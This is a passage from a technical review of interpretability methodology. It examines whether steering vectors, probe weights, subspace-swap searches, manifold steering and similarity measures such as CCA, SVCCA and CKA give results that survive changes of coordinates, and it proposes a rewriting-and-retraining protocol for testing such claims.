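Their alternative multiplies the planned change in the activation by the gradient of the output. The change is a displacement and the gradient is a functional, so their product doesn't depend on the coordinates either. For ablations of single features with a nonzero effect, the product predicted the correct sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for a linear probe. The gradient describes how the network responds to a change, which can't be determined from correlations across natural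 inputs.

### Subspace swaps that create a false pathway

Subspace swaps test the response directly, but they can mislead. Distributed alignment search, a common method, starts from a hypothesis that the network computes some variable, then trains a projection P so that swapping the subspace P projects onto changes the output as swapping that variable would. Researchers usually restrict P to orthogonal projections, but some allow any invertible linear change of coordinates, so P can be oblique.

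*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a search can connect two directions that are unrelated in the network. Suppose the first neuron is −1 when a sentence's subject is a man and 1 when it is a woman, and has no effect on the verb. The second neuron makes the verb plural when it is positive, and it is −1 for all singular subjects. "The man" therefore gives (−1,−1) and "the woman" gives (1,−1), and the network continues both with "is".

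Now suppose we swap along r = (1,1), using the functional w = (1,0) to measure the amount. With "the man" as base and "the woman" as source, the value of w differs by 2, so the new activation is (−1,−1) + 2(1,1) = (1,1), and the verb becomes "are". With another man as the source, nothing changes. The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb's number, although the first neuron has no effect on the verb.

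This swap passes the conjugation test because r and w transform as they should. Because r and w can be chosen separately, the search can find a swap that reads one feature and writes to another. Restricting P to orthogonal projections limits this freedom but doesn't remove the problem. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

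The gender effect appeared in Pythia-1B with a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two of the rotated coordinates. Swapping one of those coordinates had a strong effect on the verb across layers. Rotations alone had some effect, but less consistently. English verbs don't agree with the subject's gender, so this result is a reason for caution about the method.

The second case is harder to dismiss in advance, because Llama-3.1-8B might compute a variable for whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, replacing the base's value of that variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searching over rotations did not find such a variable, but searching over the slightly larger class of maps did.

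Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two-dimensional subspace the search had found. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while deleting random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12 percent on average. If the model used this subspace to get the carry, it should have gotten many sums with a carry wrong. Sutter and colleagues note that models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so a small drop is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use the subspace.

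They also moved activations to different points in the subspace and mapped the resulting outputs. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the two spurious cases, both groups of inputs lay in the region where the output didn't change, and the direction that separated the groups was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

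The location of the groups is better evidence than the right angle. The search swaps only the first of the two coordinates, so stretching the second doesn't affect any swap. This can remove a right angle, as shown earlier, but it doesn't move either group of inputs into a different output region.

Another check is to run the same search for a variable the network has no reason to compute. The difference between sums with and without a carry can be used to change answers by 10, but Sutter and colleagues also used it to change them by other amounts. Being able to change answers by 10 is therefore weak evidence for a carry variable.

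## Steering without depending on the coordinates

Steering adds a vector r to an activation h. By the conjugation test, a researcher working in the coordinates Ah must add Ar to get the same result, but not every method for finding r yields Ar when applied in those coordinates.

When an invertible linear map A changes the coordinates, steering with the difference between two class means has the same effect, because the difference is a displacement and transforms as the activations do. Probe weights w define a linear functional and become A⁻ᵀw, so adding them in the new coordinates is equivalent to adding A⁻¹A⁻ᵀw in the old ones.

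The functional w = (1,0) measures the first feature in the running example. Suppose we try to increase that feature by adding w to the representation. In the original coordinates, this turns (2,3) into (3,3), adding one unit of the feature. After the change of coordinates, the probe's weights are (1,−1). Adding them is equivalent to adding (2,−1) in the original network, which adds two units of the first feature and removes one unit of the second.

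The readout (1,1) hides this, because the output rises from 5 to 6 either way. With a readout of (1,2), the output would start at 8, and adding (1,0) would raise it to 9, while adding (2,−1) would leave it at 8.

### Why a probe does not determine a direction

A probe's weights determine how much any displacement changes the score, but many displacements change it equally. For w = (1,0), adding (1,0), (1,5) or (1,−2) raises the score by 1, so w alone doesn't determine which one to use. This is the intuition behind the earlier theorem of Yao and colleagues that no nonzero rule for turning functionals into displacements works in all coordinates.

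An inner product gives displacements a length, so we can choose the shortest one that raises the score by a given amount. Under the inner product xᵀGy, that displacement is a multiple of G⁻¹w. For the ordinary dot product, G is the identity, so adding a multiple of the probe weights w is the smallest change in the Euclidean sense.

If G changes to A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹ when A transforms the activations, then G⁻¹w becomes AG⁻¹w, as steering requires. But a researcher who uses the ordinary dot product in every coordinate system keeps G fixed at the identity, and the steering vector then transforms correctly only if A is orthogonal. Uniform scaling preserves the vector's direction but not its strength. Doubling all activations halves the probe's weights, but the steering vector should double, so it ends up a quarter of the correct length.

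### Converting probe weights with the covariance

The covariance matrix Σ of the activations defines an inner product, G = Σ⁻¹, which converts w into the displacement Σw. If we change coordinates by a matrix A, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and w becomes A⁻ᵀw, so the displacement becomes (AΣAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀw) = AΣw. This is the original displacement written in the new coordinates, so the conversion works for every invertible A.

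Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) developed the conversion for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Dividing Σw by the variance of the probe's score gives a linear regression estimate of the average change in each neuron's activity when the score rises by one.

If the two features of the running example vary independently with variance one, Σ is the identity and Σw = (1,0). After applying A, the covariance is [[2,1],[1,1]] and the weights are (1,−1), so the conversion gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1,0), which is Au, the correct displacement.

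One example in the paper by Haufe and colleagues has the same form. The first sensor records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best weights for recovering the signal are (1,−1), so the second sensor gets a large weight for cancelling the heartbeat even though it records none of the signal. In another example, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first because the noise in the two channels is correlated. Applying the conversion to these weights gives (1,0), the direction of the difference between the class means.

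That agreement holds in general. The LEACE paper shows that an unpenalized least-squares probe for two classes has weights w proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations and δ is the difference between the class means, so Σw is a multiple of δ. A researcher with labeled activations can compute δ directly. Multiplying w by Σ is useful when only a finished probe and unlabeled activations are available.

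It does not fix a probe whose penalty depended on the coordinates. In the earlier example with an L2 penalty, the probes fitted before and after applying A still give different displacements when converted to the same coordinates.

The conversion also depends on correlations in the data. If the two features have a correlation of 0.5, Σw is (1, 0.5), so steering towards the first feature also adds some of the second. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses the formula for several probes, ΣW(WᵀΣW)⁻¹, where the columns of W are the probes' weights. Adding one column of the result to the representation raises one probe's score by 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Including a probe for the second feature therefore makes the first displacement (1, 0) again, though features without a probe can still change.

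*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compared the difference of class means with the weights of a linear classifier, using activations from image classifiers. It established a concept's true direction from the changes in activations between paired images with and without the concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin. In all 13 convolutional layers of one image classifier design, on three datasets, the difference of means had a higher cosine with this direction than the linear classifier's weights did, though the weights separated the classes better. Using changes in activations as the reference favors the difference of means, but they are the relevant standard for a steering vector.

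The distinction also matters for concept sensitivity tests, which take the dot product of the output's gradient and a concept vector. The gradient is a functional, so the concept vector must be a displacement. With the readout (1,2), the probe weights give a sensitivity of 1 in the original coordinates and 0 after A, while the displacement u gives 1 in both.

### Strength

A steering coefficient has meaning only relative to the length of the vector it multiplies. If that vector is the unscaled difference between class means, a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the full difference in any linear coordinates. Rescaling the vector to length one makes the result depend on the coordinates, because changing coordinates can change lengths.

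In the running example, u and v both start with length one. A maps v to (1, 1), and rescaling that to length one gives (0.71, 0.71). Adding the rescaled vector contributes only 0.71 units of the second feature, while adding u still contributes a full unit of the first. The second feature would therefore appear harder to steer than the first, although the two were equally easy to steer before A was applied.

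Yao and colleagues find several conventions for setting the length of steering vectors. Activation Addition leaves its vectors unscaled. Contrastive Activation Addition equalizes their lengths across behaviors but not across layers, even though activations in the residual stream grow from layer to layer. Wollschläger and colleagues rescale an optimized refusal direction to the length of a difference of means. Uniform scaling preserves this match because it changes both lengths by the same factor, but a general linear map may not.

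In another study that Yao and colleagues examine, Li and colleagues rescale the direction to length one and multiply it by the standard deviation of the activations along it. This works under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. But for the probe (1, −1) after A, it adds (0.5, −0.5), which is equivalent to adding (1, −0.5) in the original coordinates. The first feature rises by one standard deviation, as intended, but the second falls by half a standard deviation.

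Combining this calibration with the covariance conversion fixes both the direction and the strength. Adding the vector Σw/√(wᵀΣw) to h raises the probe's score w·h by one standard deviation, and this vector transforms the same way h does under every invertible linear map. For any other displacement r with w·r ≠ 0, we can choose the coefficient so that the score rises by a chosen number of standard deviations. The standard deviation depends on the dataset, so a report of the strength must name the dataset.

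| Vector added | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, unscaled | holds | holds | holds |
| Difference of means, rescaled to length one | holds | fails | fails |
| Displacement rescaled to another displacement's length | holds | holds | fails |
| Probe weights as fitted | holds | fails | fails |
| Unit-length probe weights times the standard deviation along them | holds | holds | fails |
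| Covariance times probe weights, divided by the score's standard deviation | holds | holds | holds |

The rows for probes assume that the fitting did not use a penalty that depends on the coordinates.

None of these conventions predicts how much the output will change. Guo and colleagues fitted probes that predict an answer's log-probability from the activation's component along a sparse autoencoder feature, then steered along that feature by a quarter of a standard deviation. In the four models they tested, the median effect per unit of displacement was only 0.25 to 0.76 percent of the probe's coefficient. The gradient multiplied by the displacement predicted the effect almost exactly at this step size. When the step matched the feature's largest observed activation, this prediction still had the right sign in nearly all cases, but at five times that size it failed for most features.

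### Different vectors with the same effect

So far, different lists of numbers have stood for the same displacement in different coordinates. Within one network, different displacements can also have the same effect on the output. With the readout (1,1), adding (1,−1) never changes the output. The vectors (1,0) and (2,−1) differ by (1,−1), which is why they produced the same output earlier.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalize this observation:

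1. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. For a small coefficient α, adding αv changes the logits by approximately αJv.
2. The null space of J consists of the vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0.
3. For any such v₀, J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order.
4. If the null space contains any nonzero vector, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect as v.

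The algebra is correct, but a language model may not have such a null space. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every dimension, so it usually has many more rows than columns. If we add the vector just before the readout matrix, J is that matrix, and the diversity condition guarantees that its null space contains only zero. Before a final RMSNorm, lengthening h doesn't change the output, so h is in the null space. But h differs from prompt to prompt, and a vector with no effect on any prompt must lie in the null space for every prompt.

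Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space without computing J. They used the covariance of activations on 200 prompts and counted the singular values above 0.01. At three layers, they found effective ranks of 57 to 63 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, and 116 to 139 for Qwen2.5-3B, which has 2,048. They report that the null space makes up about 94 percent of the dimensions in Llama and 86 to 88 percent in Qwen, but their own formula gives about 98 to 99 percent and 93 to 94 percent.

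The larger problem is that the covariance measures where activations vary, not which directions affect the output. If the second neuron of the running example were 3 on every prompt, its variance would be zero, but adding to it would still change the output. In addition, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so this method would have found a "null space" covering at least 95 percent of Llama's activation dimensions whatever the model computed. Guo and colleagues likewise note that the small span of the activations they observed does not imply that activations in general occupy few dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between the covariance and J.

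### What the steering experiments show

In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a steering vector v for each of five traits, including formality and sentiment, using 50 pairs of contrasting prompts per trait. They steered each model at its middle layer with v, and then with v plus a random unit vector perpendicular to v. Classifiers scored the trait in the outputs for 100 new prompts. They measured the difference between the two sets of scores with Cohen's d, the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

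A small d does not establish equivalence. If we treat the two sets of 100 scores as independent samples, a d of 0.12 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.40, which extends well beyond the threshold. Sampling noise alone would produce an average absolute d of about 0.11 between two identical distributions. The results are therefore consistent with either no difference or a modest one. The perturbation may also have been small relative to v, because it had length one and the formula for v does not rescale v.

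The effect sizes also compare one steered model with another. The paper plots trait scores at a coefficient of zero, but gives no effect size for steering relative to no steering. If v barely changed the trait, almost any other vector would appear equivalent to it.

This concern is sharper for a second experiment, which compared v with the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet d was only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as striking evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so its negative would have been equally valid. If the component raised sentiment as much as v did, its negative should lower it, at least for small steps. The component and its negative could both match v only if neither v nor the component had much effect.

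The paper does compare steering with no steering in a test on the logits. This time the perpendicular vector had the same length as v. The table gives the distance between the logits in each pair of conditions.

| Model and trait | No steering vs. v | v vs. v plus perpendicular vector | v vs. random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, formality | 119.12 | 64.36 | 136.58 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.88 | 98.70 | 144.28 |
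| Qwen, formality | 43.73 | 40.93 | 57.78 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.06 | 118.24 | 165.91 |

A vector in the null space would leave the logits nearly unchanged, at least for small steps. Across all five traits, the perpendicular vector moved them 54 to 84 percent as far as v did in Llama, and 85 to 105 percent in Qwen. Random perpendicular vectors are therefore not in the null space. There is no reason to expect them to be, because a change of coordinates can change which vectors are perpendicular to v but not which vectors are in the null space.

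Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize instead that the second distance is only 0.47 to 0.73 times the third. Geometry explains much of this. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moves the activation by the length of v, while replacing v with a random vector moves it by about √2 times that length. If all directions affected the logits equally, the ratio would be about 0.71, which is close to Qwen's ratios of 0.67 to 0.73.

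Random vectors can change the logits a lot but barely affect a trait score. To first order, the change in a single score is the dot product of its gradient and the displacement. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has about 1/64 of the effect of an equally long vector along the gradient. Venkatesh and Kurapath give a similar explanation in an appendix, describing the changes from a random perturbation as diffuse and incoherent.

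If adding a vector v to a model's activations changes a formality score, that does not show that v is the model's direction for formality. To first order, v's effect on the score stays the same when we add to v any displacement whose product with the score's gradient is zero, and such displacements fill all but one of the dimensions. Many other vectors would therefore change the score about as much as v does. Measuring other traits and the full output distribution would rule out many of them.

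### Steering along a curve

Steering with a single vector works only if the same displacement suits every starting activation. No single displacement does so for features that lie on a curve. If the months form a circle, the straight path from January to July passes through the center, which is equally far from every month.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a model that predicts normally distributed numbers. The model's activations for different means lie along a curve. Steering from a mean of 300 towards 700 by adding the difference between the average activations for each produced outputs with a mean of 500 along the way, but their variance was much too large. Following the curve kept the outputs close to the intended distribution.

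In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To steer from one day to another, they replaced the activation with successive points on this curve. Linear steering used points on the straight line between the two days' averages.

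Along the curve, probability moved through the days in order, but along the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the outputs strayed from a curve fitted to the model's ordinary outputs. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along curved paths and 0.93 along straight ones. For ages, it was 5.21 along curved paths and 13.49 along straight ones. Both paths end at the same activation, so the difference comes from the points in between. The choice of path matters most when the target lies between the averages or when a step is too short or too long.

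Steering along a curve requires more choices than steering along a straight line, which takes only a vector and a coefficient. A researcher must specify the points the curve passes through, their order, and whether the ends join. The starting point also matters, because moving forward three days requires a different displacement from Monday than from Thursday. Replacing the whole activation discards whatever else it encoded about the prompt, so the researcher must also decide what to preserve.

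Wurgaft and colleagues describe every such path as a geodesic, the shortest path under an inner product that may vary from place to place. Straight lines are the shortest paths under any constant inner product, not just the Euclidean one that they associate with straight paths. An invertible linear map therefore takes the straight path between two activations to the straight path between their images, although its length may change.

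A smooth curve through class averages also transforms with the activations under a linear map if each average's position along the curve comes from the concept, such as the number of the day. But Wurgaft and colleagues first reduced the activations to 64 principal components, which depend on the coordinates. Their formula for a geometry based on activation density also depends on the coordinates, because it multiplies the Euclidean inner product by a factor that is small where activations are common.

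Their third geometry measures a step by the change it causes in the output distribution. Its inner product is JᵀMJ, where J now contains the derivatives of the output and M measures distances between outputs. JᵀMJ transforms correctly under every linear map, but they add a small multiple of the identity to give every direction a positive length, and this term does not transform correctly. In directions that don't affect the output, only the added term determines the path.

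Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the resulting paths matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. They take this as evidence that activations and outputs share a geometry. But they searched only within the first 32 principal components of the activations, which already favors paths close to natural activations.

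Other methods reduce the need for labels or a known order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval et al., 2026) learns a geometry without labeled class averages or a prescribed cyclic or sequential order. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) steers in a space of polynomial features and reports better results than steering with linear principal components, especially where the activations are strongly curved. Polynomial kernels are built from dot products, so a general linear map of the activations can change the result.

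Raval and colleagues measure curvature by dividing the distance between two points along the data by the straight-line distance between them. For months arranged on a circle, this ratio is 1.57 for opposite months and 1.01 for neighboring ones. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses the same ratio to decide when a curved path is worthwhile, and finds that straight and curved paths nearly coincide where the ratio is low. Rotations and uniform scaling preserve the ratio, but other linear maps can change it.

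The clearest successes so far involve concepts that have a known order and that the model names in its output, such as weekdays and ages. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether the approach also works for refusal or sycophancy, for which researchers don't know the right curve in advance.

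## Testing a finding by rewriting and retraining

Algebra can show whether a single formula, such as a cosine or a projection, gives the same result after a change of coordinates. But most analyses combine several fitted steps, and the full sequence is difficult to check by hand. A researcher can instead rewrite the network in randomly chosen coordinates, rerun the whole analysis and see whether the finding changes. Repeating the analysis on networks trained from other random seeds tests whether the finding extends beyond one training run.

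### Writing down the claim

Yao and colleagues propose that a claim about a representation should specify four things:

1. the transformations that count as mere changes of description
2. the kind of object measured, such as a displacement, a functional or a subspace, and how it changes under those transformations
3. the procedure that produces the object from the activations
4. the property asserted of the object

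When the procedure is run on transformed activations, it must return the transformed object, and the property must hold for that object exactly when it holds for the original. The transformations must include every rewriting the architecture allows at the point where the activations are read, so the claim has to name that point.

Suppose a researcher reports that formality and politeness have similar directions in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm. The allowed transformations there are rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. The objects are two displacements, the procedure for finding them is to subtract class means, and the property is a cosine above 0.5. This claim meets the conditions because these transformations preserve cosines. The same claim about a head's value vectors does not meet them, because the allowed transformations there include every invertible matrix, and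 some of these change the cosine.

Specifying the mathematical object used in each experiment can reveal that two experiments test different things. In the refusal study by Arditi and colleagues, steering used a displacement whose length mattered, while ablation used only the line along which it points. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments but argue that neither one establishes the conclusion drawn from them together, that there is a single refusal direction.

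A researcher can make almost any claim meet the conditions by allowing fewer transformations or asserting a weaker property. Yao and colleagues therefore measure a claim's strength by the largest class of transformations for which it holds. The table gives this class for some common quantities in their audit.

| Largest class that preserves the quantity | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map plus a shift | rank of the centered activations; dimension of the intersection of two subspaces |
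| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | cosines between directions; nearest neighbors; ratios between the variances of principal components |
| Rotations and reflections | lengths and distances; number of singular values above a fixed threshold; an autoencoder's reconstruction error |
| Reordering and sign flips of an autoencoder's features | its sparsity penalty |

A quantity's class can depend on how a researcher estimates it. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which activations lie. Yao and colleagues put it in the second row, but Klabunde and colleagues list it as unaffected by any affine map. Stretching a smooth surface doesn't change its dimension, but it can change an estimate based on distances between neighboring points in a finite sample.

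### The protocol

1. Write down the four parts of the claim and the reading point, and list the maps the architecture allows there.
2. Run the analysis several times on the original network, changing only the random seeds used for sampling and fitting. This shows how much the result varies without any rewriting.
3. Draw about ten random allowed maps at each of several condition numbers κ, such as 1, 3, 10 and 30. Where any invertible matrix is allowed, multiply a random orthogonal matrix, a stretch with factors between 1 and κ, and another random orthogonal matrix. At a ReLU layer, combine a random permutation with positive factors whose largest is κ times the smallest.
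4. Insert each map at the reading point, followed by its inverse, and confirm that the outputs stay the same apart from rounding.
5. Run the entire analysis again, including every fit and every choice of threshold or penalty. Convert the results to the original coordinates before comparing them. A displacement r′ becomes A⁻¹r′, a functional w′ becomes Aᵀw′, and a number such as an accuracy needs no conversion.
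6. Repeat the analysis on models trained from other seeds.

If the architecture allows only rotations or permutations, κ is always 1 and only the random draws vary. For other architectures, larger values of κ matter because a mild stretch can leave a fragile finding unchanged.

Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so the last step should compare scalar measurements, such as the effect of an ablation, rather than vectors or neuron indices. The two tests have four possible combinations of results.

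| After rewriting | Across seeds | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| survives | recurs | a property of the functions this training recipe tends to produce |
| survives | does not recur | a property of this model's function, which other models may not share |
| changes | recurs | a regularity in the coordinates that training selects |
| changes | does not recur | a fact about one set of weights |

The large principal components that recur across image classifiers belong in the third row, because a rewriting can change them.

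A false claim can pass both tests. An analysis that always returned the same answer would pass, and so could the misleading subspace swaps described earlier. The protocol therefore needs controls that could expose a false finding, such as shuffled labels or an untrained network.

### Why one step can limit a whole pipeline

If every step of an analysis transforms correctly under some class of maps, the whole analysis does too. Suppose a researcher computes a difference of means, compares it with another direction by cosine, and then sets a steering strength from the length of the difference. The first step transforms correctly under any affine map, the second under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, and the third only under rotations and reflections. Yao and colleagues conclude that, in general, an analysis is only as invariant as its most restrictive step.

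There are exceptions, because one step can remove a dependence that another would have had. For example, subtracting the mean from the vectors before computing their cosine removes the cosine's dependence on the origin. This is a reason to test the complete pipeline as well as its parts.

In one popular method for comparing networks, which builds on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an early step can undo the invariance of a later one. Let X and Y be two tables of activations for the same inputs, with one row per input, one column per neuron, and the mean of each column subtracted. CCA finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The similarity score is the average of the correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either table changes the weights that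 CCA finds but not the correlations, so the score stays the same.

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) added a step before CCA that keeps only enough principal components to explain 99 percent of each table's variance. They describe the combined method as invariant to affine maps, but the added step depends on variances, which most linear maps change.

Suppose a ReLU layer has two uncorrelated neurons with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The first neuron accounts for 99.01 percent of the variance, so SVCCA drops the second. Multiplying the second neuron by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged, but SVCCA now drops the first neuron. Comparing the original network with the rewritten copy gives a CCA score of 1 and an SVCCA score of 0. With a factor of 10 instead of 100, SVCCA would keep both neurons in the copy and still give a score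 of 1, so a test limited to small condition numbers would miss the problem.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that SVCCA is invariant to an invertible map only if the retained subspace stays the same. Raghu and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect when batch normalization slightly lowered the similarity between a layer's activations before and after it. They attribute the drop to a change in the directions that capture 99 percent of the variance. Some papers still described SVCCA as fully invariant, including *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019).

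Dropping the first step would restore the invariance, but CCA would then give low-variance directions as much weight as any others. Raghu and colleagues included the step because they found that many of those directions are mostly noise.

The order of steps matters in relative representations too. This method replaces an activation with its cosines to the activations of a fixed set of anchor inputs. Rotations and uniform scaling don't change these cosines. García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, first subtract each neuron's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Reordering the neurons and rescaling each one then doesn't change the result, but rotations generally do. For example, if two uncorrelated neurons have standard deviations of 3 and 1, a 45-degree rotation makes both 2.24, so the normalization rescales the data differently.

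García-Castellanos and colleagues argue that little is lost in high dimensions, because a permutation can closely approximate the effect of a rotation on a Gaussian vector. But the permutation differs from vector to vector, and the cosine between an activation and an anchor is guaranteed to stay the same only if both undergo the same permutation. The normalized version did improve results when they joined networks trained on different languages, possibly because those networks differed in the scale of their neurons.

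### Three measures of similarity

CCA is one of three common ways to compare whole representations. The other two depend more on geometry.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. As Kornblith and colleagues show, this compares the inner products between all pairs of inputs in one network with those in the other. It is 1 when the two tables of inner products are proportional.

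Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains between two representations, X and Y, after X is rotated or reflected to match Y as closely as possible. It is the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q, which equals the square root of ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. A distance of 0 means the representations match exactly after alignment.

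We can compare the three measures using four inputs whose activations (h₁, h₂) are (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1). The next table compares these activations with four altered versions.

| Altered version | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All values doubled | 1 | 1 | 2.83 |
| The running example's map A | 1 | 0.80 | 1.45 |
| Second neuron replaced by h₁h₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.83 |

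The first three versions are linear rewritings of the same activations, but only under CCA are they all identical. The fourth loses a feature because h₁h₂ is uncorrelated with both original neurons on these inputs. The Procrustes distance is the same for that loss as for a harmless doubling. Dividing each table by its overall size removes the dependence on scale, and centering it removes the dependence on shifts.

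CKA can also mislead, because it gives little weight to low-variance features. If the first neuron's activations are ten times larger in both the original and the fourth version, CKA rises from 0.5 to 0.9999, while CCA stays at 0.5. Two networks can therefore have nearly perfect CKA even though one lacks a low-variance feature that the other uses.

### When full linear invariance becomes empty

Kornblith and colleagues prove that no measure invariant to every invertible matrix can distinguish representations when there are too few inputs. This limit applies to CCA, even where the architecture allows any invertible matrix and CCA's invariance is therefore appropriate.

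Suppose X and Y each have n inputs and p neurons, with n ≤ p, and the n activation vectors in each are linearly independent.

1. Add p − n rows to X to make an invertible square matrix X₊, and do the same for Y to make Y₊.
2. Let A = X₊⁻¹Y₊. This matrix is invertible, and X₊A = Y₊.
3. The first n rows of this equation say that XA = Y.

An invertible map therefore turns X into Y exactly. A measure that is unaffected by all such maps must give X and Y the same similarity to any third representation, even if X comes from a trained network and Y from a random one. If the measure is also unaffected by shifts, as CCA is, the problem extends to n = p + 1. For example, in two dimensions, an invertible affine map can take any three activations that don't lie on a line to any other three that don't.

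For the same reason, a researcher should judge a linear probe fitted to so few inputs only by its accuracy on new ones.

CCA can give unrelated representations a high score even when there are slightly more inputs than dimensions. For two unrelated Gaussian representations with p neurons each and n inputs, the expected average squared canonical correlation is p/(n − 1) when n exceeds p. With 1,000 neurons, it is 0.5 for 2,001 inputs and still 0.1 for 10,001. Any CCA score therefore needs a baseline, which can be computed by shuffling the order of the inputs in one of the two tables.

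The theorem also affects the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that different models converge on a shared representation. Yao and colleagues note that its truth depends on which representations count as the same. Convergence is nearly automatic if all invertible maps are allowed and the inputs are few, but models with different widths and training objectives are unlikely to agree if only rotations and reflections are allowed. Existing tests mostly use measures that ignore uniform scaling as well as rotations and reflections.

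Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a similarity measure should be unaffected by rotations and uniform scaling, but not by every linear map. To test this, they trained ten convolutional networks with the same architecture from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one in the same position. The accuracy was 99.3 percent with linear CKA, 45.4 percent with linear regression, and between 1.4 and 15.1 percent with the versions of CCA and SVCCA. Guessing would give about 10 percent. On transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did better than chance.

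The result shows that Euclidean geometry contains information that recurs across training runs and that CCA discards. CKA is still not a property of the function, because the map A in the table above lowers it to 0.80 between two versions of one network. At a reading point that allows A, high CKA across seeds is therefore evidence about training.

### Stitching networks together

Godfrey and colleagues tested more directly how networks from different seeds differ. They joined pairs of trained networks with a matrix called a stitching layer, froze both networks, and trained only this layer to classify images correctly. If two networks differ only by an allowed rewriting, a stitching layer from the allowed class can join them with no loss of accuracy.

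At a ReLU layer, that class consists of permutations combined with positive scaling. Testing every permutation is impossible, so Godfrey and colleagues searched over matrices with nonnegative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one, then replaced the result with the nearest permutation. Layers restricted in this way lost some accuracy, while unrestricted ones lost almost none. The restricted layers' drop in accuracy grew with depth up to the third ReLU layer and was smaller at the last.

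The loss could come from an imperfect search, from the networks computing different features, or from their distributing the same features differently across neurons. The success of unrestricted layers favors the third explanation over the second, but it isn't conclusive, because a stitching layer trained on labels only needs to pass on what the later layers use to classify images. The rest of the representation could differ.

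Godfrey and colleagues also compared the restricted layers with low-rank matrices, which lost more accuracy despite having more adjustable parameters. This is a weak control because a rank-one matrix reduces all the channels at each image position to a single number, whereas a permutation discards nothing. In their fairer comparison with sparse matrices, the permutation layers lost little accuracy for the number of nonzero weights they use.

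A second measurement avoids training on labels. Godfrey and colleagues normalized each channel and found the permutation that best matched one network to the other. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was 0.62 at an early layer and 0.44 at a later one, compared with 0.77 and 0.51 for the best orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection). However, in networks with the same number of channels in every layer, the permutation score was higher than the orthogonal score at two of the four layers measured. Permutations are orthogonal maps, so they can't fit the same data better than the best orthogonal map. The two scores must therefore differ in how they normalize the data, and the gap between them doesn't measure how much worse the match becomes when only permutations are allowed.

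The results also depend on the architecture. In networks with skip connections, stitching networks together inside residual blocks reduced accuracy more than stitching them between blocks, even with unrestricted linear layers. At one such layer inside a block in a wider network, the stitched networks did no better than chance, a result that Godfrey and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain. So two networks can reach similar accuracy even if their activations are not linearly interchangeable at every layer.

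### How the tests can mislead

A map can leave the outputs unchanged without being allowed, because any inserted matrix cancels with its inverse. For example, one can insert a rotation and its inverse after a GELU function, but no change to the original weights would make the GELU units produce the rotated activations. If a claim about a single GELU neuron fails after this rotation, it hasn't violated the rule for claims about a function. A safer version of step 4 absorbs both matrices into the neighboring weights and checks that no extra matrix remains.

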